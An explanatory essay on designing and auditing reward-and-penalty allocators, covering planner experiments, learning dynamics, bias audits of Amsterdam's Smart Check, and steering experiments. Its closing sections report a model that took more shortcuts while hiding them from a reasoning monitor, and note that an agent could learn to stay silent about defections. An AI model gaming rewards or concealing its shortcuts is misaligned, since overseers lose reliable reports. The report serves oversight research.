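In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained a planner that gives extra points to the players of a game or takes points away, but does not play the game itself. The players are simple learning programs that repeatedly adjust their chance of cooperating in whichever direction earns them more.

The planner tries to raise the players' combined earnings, not counting its own payments, so a payment helps only by changing what the players learn. It therefore estimates how each payment would change the players' next adjustment, and how that adjustment would change their earnings. It also incurs a small cost for every reward or punishment.

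The planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once cooperation was common. This saves money because the planner acts only in the less common case. If players cooperate in 10 percent of rounds, it pays rewards in those rounds rather than punishing defection in the other 90 percent. When 99 percent of moves are cooperative, punishing the remaining 1 percent is cheaper. An allocator that can withhold a share for free wouldn't have this reason to start with rewards.

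The table shows the probability that both players cooperated at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In Stag Hunt, players do best if both cooperate, but may defect because they fear that the other will.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004 percent | 3.7 percent | 0.004 percent |
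| Planner | 98.7 percent | 99.0 percent | 99.1 percent |
| After the planner is switched off | 0.48 percent | 53.8 percent | 99.6 percent |
| Planner can only move points between players | 91.4 percent | 98.9 percent | 69.2 percent |
| Planner has to estimate the value of outcomes | 61.3 percent | 52.2 percent | 96.0 percent |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation disappeared once the planner stopped, so an allocator can't assume that recipients will keep contributing out of habit. The fourth row is closest to an allocator with a fixed pool, which can reward one recipient only at the others' expense. Poor information reduced cooperation more than this restriction did. When the planner had to estimate values in the prisoner's dilemma, it handed out about four times as much in rewards and punishments and got much less cooperation.

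### How learners lose forgiveness and regain it

Recipients also learn from one another. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulated 2,500 selfish learners who all played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with each other. They ended up always defecting when they learned at the same speed, but when their learning speeds varied, they reached generous tit-for-tat and earned nearly as much as they would have from full cooperation.

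Each learner's strategy consists of two probabilities. *Reciprocity* is the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and *forgiveness* is the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. A player who cooperates loses half a point, and the other player gains one point. Learners repeatedly adjust both probabilities in the direction that most increases their own average payoff.

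With these payoffs, an extra act of cooperation benefits a player only if it raises the other player's probability of cooperating in return by more than 0.5. That increase equals the other player's reciprocity minus their forgiveness. In the random starting population it averages about zero, so at first everyone learns to cooperate less. Forgiveness collapses in both versions, but the versions differ in how reciprocity changes during that collapse.

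If everyone learns at the same speed, reciprocity falls along with forgiveness. By the time nobody forgives, too few learners still reward cooperation, and the population ends up defecting permanently.

If learning speeds vary, the fast learners become near-permanent defectors while the slow ones have hardly changed. Against these defectors, the slow learners' reciprocity rarely matters, but their forgiveness loses them points in nearly every round. In a population of only such defectors, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity. Slow learners who started with high reciprocity therefore end up close to tit-for-tat.

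These slow learners make cooperation advantageous again. Other players respond by reciprocating more, which increases the advantage. Forgiveness then recovers until players forgive about half of all defections, the limit given by the formula for generous tit-for-tat. If they forgave more, defectors would gain. When Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed the strategies in 500 simulations of each type of population, the varied populations always recovered high reciprocity and the uniform ones never did.

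Small random errors in learning also led uniform populations to something like generous tit-for-tat, so varied speeds are not the only remedy. Variation had mixed results in groups of ten, and in some games cooperation offered too little benefit for any amount of variation to sustain it. Each player considered only the other's last move, and no allocator controlled a shared pool.

The result still matters for a resource shared by AI agents. If all the agents are copies of one model and learn from the same data at the same speed, they may all stop forgiving at once, leaving no reciprocators to help cooperation recover. An operator could test whether staggering their updates helps. When training an allocator, the operator should also vary the learning speeds of the simulated recipients. Otherwise, the allocator may be trained for more defection than it will encounter in use.

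### Written instructions and fine-tuning

An operator has two main ways to give a language model an allocation rule: writing the rule into the instructions the model reads before each decision, or fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples or rewards until it tends to follow the rule without being told. A third method, activation steering, alters the model's internal signals while it runs.

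Written instructions are easy to change, and an appeal panel can easily inspect them, but models follow them unevenly. Many of Vaid's agents cheated despite their instructions, and small changes in wording altered models' choices in Rehm's simulation and in *AllocBench*. In a long-running allocator, recipients' pleas for exceptions could also lead the model to depart from the rule.

Fine-tuning may make a rule harder for such messages to override, because the rule no longer depends only on text in front of the model. It also makes the rule harder to inspect and slower to change. If the training examples include only recipients who could have paid, the model may learn to penalise every low return. The best evidence that a trained policy can last is the planner built by Koster and colleagues, which worked over 40 rounds and in three successive games. That planner was a small network that took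 only numbers as input, so nobody could try to persuade it with words, and its success does not show that a fine-tuned language model would be equally consistent.

A useful comparison would give the same base model the same rule by each method. Both versions would then allocate resources for several hundred rounds while facing sympathetic stories, irrelevant details and changes of wording. Small error rates matter over many rounds. If a model departs from the cluster's rule in 1 percent of its weekly decisions about each lab, and the errors are independent, about 41 percent of labs will receive at least one wrong decision within a year.

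Ordinary software can do the arithmetic for a rule as precise as the cluster's without such drift. A language model could still summarise a lab's reply or explain a penalty, while staff decide whether the lab's excuse is valid.

### When simulated recipients differ from real ones

Most trained allocators learn on simulated recipients, and a small difference in how real recipients behave can make a penalty too weak to deter them. Suppose the simulated recipients value the next round at 0.95 times the present one. As calculated earlier, three rounds of exclusion then deter them. If real recipients are poorer and value the next round at 0.8, they lose about 28 units from three rounds of exclusion but gain 35.7 by defecting, so deterring them would take five rounds. An allocator trained on the simulated recipients would keep imposing three-round exclusions, which would hurt real recipients without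 deterring them.

A planner trained in simulation can recommend policies far from what people would accept. The AI Economist, for example, recommended tax rates above 50 percent at every income, and up to 80 percent for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that this would be politically acceptable, and point out that real people use rules of thumb and have biases that simulated agents may lack. The simulated agents did resemble real people in one respect, because they learned to avoid tax by moving income between years.

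Designers can predict people's behaviour by copying their recorded behaviour or by inferring what they want and what they will do to get it. Copying fails when a new rule makes a whole group change its behaviour at once. If every lab in the cluster lends mainly because the others do, records from good years will not predict what happens after a few labs stop lending. Inferring goals is also difficult because different goals can explain the same choices.

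One remedy is to alternate between simulation and human play. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a method that starts with random redistribution. Researchers record how people play and vote, use virtual players to train a better allocator, test it on new people, and repeat. With each cycle, the data come from a rule closer to the one people will eventually face. After about seven cycles, the allocator was more popular than strong rules designed by researchers.

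Repeated data collection also lets recipients influence the rule. If they know that the operator will train on their behaviour, they could defect together for a few rounds so that the allocator is trained on low returns and requires smaller contributions. The operator can make this harder by fixing the required contribution in advance.

More cycles would not add types of recipient missing from the experiments. Every virtual player in the common-pool study could contribute, so the planner could not learn to distinguish Lab A from Lab C. Before using such a planner, an operator should add recipients with failed harvests, broken machines and missing records to the simulation, and give the allocator the information it needs to recognise them.

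## Auditing an allocator

Simulating failed harvests and missing records helps only if the designers think of the right failures. Once an allocator is running, an auditor can check what it does to real recipients. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. An operator therefore can't rely on tests done before launch.

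### A good average that hides a locked-out group

Suppose an allocator shares water among 1,000 farms each month, and every farm owes a monthly fee. Around 40 of the 100 hill farms pay at a post office that often passes the money on late, so the allocator records those payments as missed. It readmits an excluded farm only after a payment arrives on time. An auditor uses the post office's receipts to find out who really paid. All the numbers here are invented.

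| After one year | 900 valley farms | 100 hill farms | All farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms with water that paid last month | 883 of 892 (99 percent) | 65 of 66 (98 percent) | 948 of 958 (99 percent) |
| Farms that always paid but lost their water at least once | 17 of 855 (2 percent) | 38 of 95 (40 percent) | 55 of 950 (6 percent) |
| Median exclusion so far | 3 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| Excluded farms that returned and paid again | 45 of 53 (85 percent) | 8 of 42 (19 percent) | 53 of 95 (56 percent) |
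| Appeals won | 10 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 14 of 24 |

An operator who looked only at the first row would see near-perfect cooperation, because that row leaves out excluded farms. Of all farms, including the excluded ones, 95 percent paid and have water, but only 65 percent of hill farms did and do. At least 30 of the 34 hill farms still without water had always paid.

The second row depends on evidence that the allocator did not produce. In a larger scheme, the auditor would have to check a separate random sample from each group, including recipients who were never penalised. A sample of 100 farms from the whole scheme would include only about ten hill farms. Even if the auditor found no mistakes among those ten, the true error rate for hill farms could plausibly be as high as 26 percent. With 60 hill farms and no mistakes, the limit would be about 5 percent.

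The auditor also has to include exclusions that haven't ended. The eight hill farms that returned may have been out for only three months, like valley farms, so an average of completed exclusions wouldn't show the problem.

Few hill farms appealed, but all that did won. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that decisions are correct. In Michigan, for example, unemployment claimants missed deadlines to appeal that they had never heard about. An appeal process may also do little to increase trust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal increased benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

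Finally, the auditor should compare the allocator with a simple baseline, such as a rule that readmits every farm after three months. On the same records, this rule would also have wrongly excluded the 55 farms, but they would have got their water back after three months unless another late payment excluded them again. The farms were therefore accused because of faulty records, but they stayed out because of the allocator's condition for readmission. Replaying old records can't show how farms would have behaved under the baseline, so the operator would have to try it on some randomly chosen canals to find out.

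### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of this testing on Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to decide which needed investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants and visit them at home, but a flag did not stop anyone's benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

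Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later spent eight months auditing the model. It compared the errors for different groups in four ways. These are the results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6 percent | 53.0 percent |
| Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigation | 39.6 percent | 33.3 percent |
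| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7 percent | 17.7 percent |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigation | 25.9 percent | 43.9 percent |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the second. The results differ between measures because, judging from the figures, about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. If the model flagged both groups equally often and was wrong about the same share of those flagged, it would wrongly flag the same number per 1,000 applicants in each group. But those mistakes would be spread over 400 non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 530 Dutch ones, so the last measure would still differ between the groups.

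Those percentages may themselves be biased, because they come from earlier investigators' judgments, and the city admitted that these were partly subjective.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the third measure, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The last measure is more useful for an allocator that imposes penalties, because it gives the risk that a compliant recipient faces. This is the same false positive rate that weakened deterrence in the earlier calculations.

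Before launch, the city ran the model on about 11 months of recent applications, and experts rechecked those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as those with Western ones. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few operators do, and found that they made more mistakes about women and Dutch nationals.

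The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals. It did the reverse for the other applications. This almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

In mid-2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men.

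Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for a flag too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed. Some of the reversal could be chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 women and 8.2 percent of 800 men, the rate for women would also be 22 percent higher, but random variation could easily produce that difference. The model had replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's.

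The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy. The project's manager had wanted another year of testing, but acknowledged that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the project from the start, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

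The bias continued after the pilot ended, because the city went back to caseworkers whose own errors it had measured but not corrected. If an audit compares an allocator only with perfect fairness, the operator can't learn from it whether the alternative is better.

Data protection law prevented the city from giving the auditors individual records. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, the auditors instead sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the auditors had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. An operator can keep its results reproducible by saving each version of the model with the data it used.

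Official descriptions are a poor substitute for an audit. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. But the entry still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff, as the city believed before the pilot.

### Changing one input at a time

Group statistics can reveal a difference without showing what caused it. In a *controlled probe*, the auditor gives the allocator two cases that differ in one detail and compares the penalties. Koster and colleagues did this when they gave their planner a false figure for the size of the pool.

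The auditor should write down the correct answer before running each probe, because some details ought to change the penalty. Suppose a lab in the computing cluster is missing 1,200 hours and last defected 11 months ago. Under the cluster's rule, it should lose 1,800 hours.

| Change to the case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The lab has a different name | Still 1,800 hours |
| The lab describes the same facts more emotionally | Still 1,800 hours |
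| The pool is half empty | Still 1,800 hours, though a pool-dependent rule would be harsher |
| Electricity readings confirm that the missing hours came from a breakdown | No penalty |
| The two logs disagree | No penalty while staff investigate |
| The last defection was 13 months ago | 1,500 hours |

A language model may give different answers to the same case, so the auditor has to run both versions many times. If the model penalises labs with one name 90 percent of the time and labs with another 80 percent of the time, about 200 runs of each version give a four in five chance of detecting the difference. The auditor should vary the layout of a case as well as its facts, since Rehm's agents approved a removal much more often when the preview did not show it.

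*Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes the principle behind such probes. A model's result should stay the same when someone changes a sensitive characteristic, such as from a non-Western background to a Western one.

But Smart Check could have passed that test while treating groups very differently. Nationality was not among its inputs, so changing only an applicant's nationality would not have changed the score. The bias came through other inputs that differ between groups. To find it, an auditor would have to change those inputs too, using evidence on how they vary with nationality, or compare real outcomes by group, as Lighthouse Reports did.

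Probes that change only one input can also miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that the reweighted model might still treat women with a migration background unfairly, even if it treated migrants fairly overall. Fifteen inputs already make 105 pairs to test.

### Forgiving language and unforgiving choices

An allocator built on a language model can also explain its penalties, but an auditor who judges it by those explanations may be misled. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) shows why in an experiment that used activation steering to make Qwen 2.5-7B more forgiving.

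They first needed a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to forgiveness. The model answered 50 questions under ten different instructions, five of which encouraged second chances and five of which encouraged caution and accountability. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rated every answer from 0 to 100 for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the forgiving answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less. The average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of answer gave them the direction *x*. While the model played, they added a multiple of it at layer 20 of the model's 28:

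steered activity = normal activity + β × *x*

A positive steering coefficient β pushes the model towards forgiveness, and a negative one pushes it away. β was kept between −3 and 3 because stronger steering made the answers less coherent.

The model then played five games in eight versions. In a trust game, it decided how much of $100 to send to a partner who had previously returned nothing. The partner would receive triple the amount sent and could return any part of it. In a costly punishment game, another player had taken $15 too much from a shared pool, and the model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15. In a partner choice game, it chose between a player who had returned a fair share in eight of ten earlier games and one who had done so in two. The other games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a choice of how to divide $100 between a partner who had repaid and one who had not.

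As β increased, GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers as more forgiving in every game. But in the trust, costly punishment and partner choice games, the steered model's choices became less forgiving. In the trust game, it wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, its answers had tended to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and focus on what it might gain by investing.

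Negative steering had mixed effects, and in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma it raised the forgiveness ratings. Steering sometimes changed the model's choices as well as its words. When Sun and Zhang steered the model towards altruism, the average amount it gave away in a simple sharing game rose from $15 to $55. But when the model had to compensate someone it had harmed, strong steering tripled its altruism ratings and raised its payment by only 50%.

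They also found a partly separate direction for how forgiving the model expected others to be. An allocator could therefore become harsher because it expects recipients to default again, even if its own attitude to forgiveness hasn't changed. Probes that vary the recipient's past repayments would help an auditor tell whether the allocator's expectations or its attitude had changed.

The study is good evidence that a model's language and choices can differ in how forgiving they are, but weak evidence of how often they do. It tested one older model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini selected the examples that defined forgiveness and then rated the results, so the steering may have pushed the model toward text that GPT-4.1-mini rates highly. The model made single decisions after reading about past behaviour, with no later rounds in which a partner could respond. It also played as a participant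 with its own money at stake, whereas an allocator divides other people's money.

People can also disagree about which choices were unforgiving. Sending $30 to someone who kept everything last time is still a second chance, and choosing the more reliable partner may only be prudent. An auditor can avoid this argument by using the published rule as the standard and taking the size and length of each penalty from the payment records. The tone of a letter doesn't change the penalty, since a recipient who is kindly refused water is still excluded.

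Explanations can still help an auditor decide where to look. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that a monitor that read a model's written reasoning was much better at detecting cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. Written reasoning can reveal an intention that isn't visible in a single decision. If an allocator writes that it will exclude a lab because the lab's staff complained last month, the auditor should search the records for similar cases.

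### Penalties that suppress disclosure

Such evidence becomes less useful if a model learns that openness lowers its score. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. Google examined a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without properly doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

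Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

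The closest parallel in allocation is an AI agent whose developer rewards it in training for the shares it receives. If every honest report of a defection reduces the agent's next share, training will favour silence, even if nobody intends it to. An agent that receives no further training would not change in this way, though it might still work out from the published rule that it would receive more by staying silent.

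People can see without training that admitting a defection may bring a penalty. They may still be honest out of conscience or because they fear discovery, so Google's figures can't predict how many would stop reporting. Google's model was also writing out its reasoning as it worked, while a farmer who admits a missed payment is knowingly making a statement to an authority. In both cases, though, a penalty that depends on disclosure makes disclosure less attractive, and the operator then loses evidence about both the defection and its cause.

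The cluster's rule can reward a lab for hiding a defection. A lab that admits to 1,200 missing hours loses 1,500. If the operator catches 90 percent of defections, a lab that says nothing loses 1,350 hours on average (0.9 × 1,500). The operator could fix this by taking between 1,200 and 1,350 hours from labs that report themselves. At 1,275 hours, for example, a lab would lose less by reporting than by hiding, but would still be worse off for having defected. A lab that reports a real breakdown should lose nothing, or it will have little reason to explain the next one.

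An auditor also needs some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone confessing. Each year, the auditor could check a random 2 percent of recipients and promise not to penalise anything found. This would barely weaken deterrence, because recipients wouldn't know in advance who would be chosen. If self-reported defections fell by half while the random checks found as many as before, the operator would know that recipients were reporting fewer of their defections rather than cooperating more.
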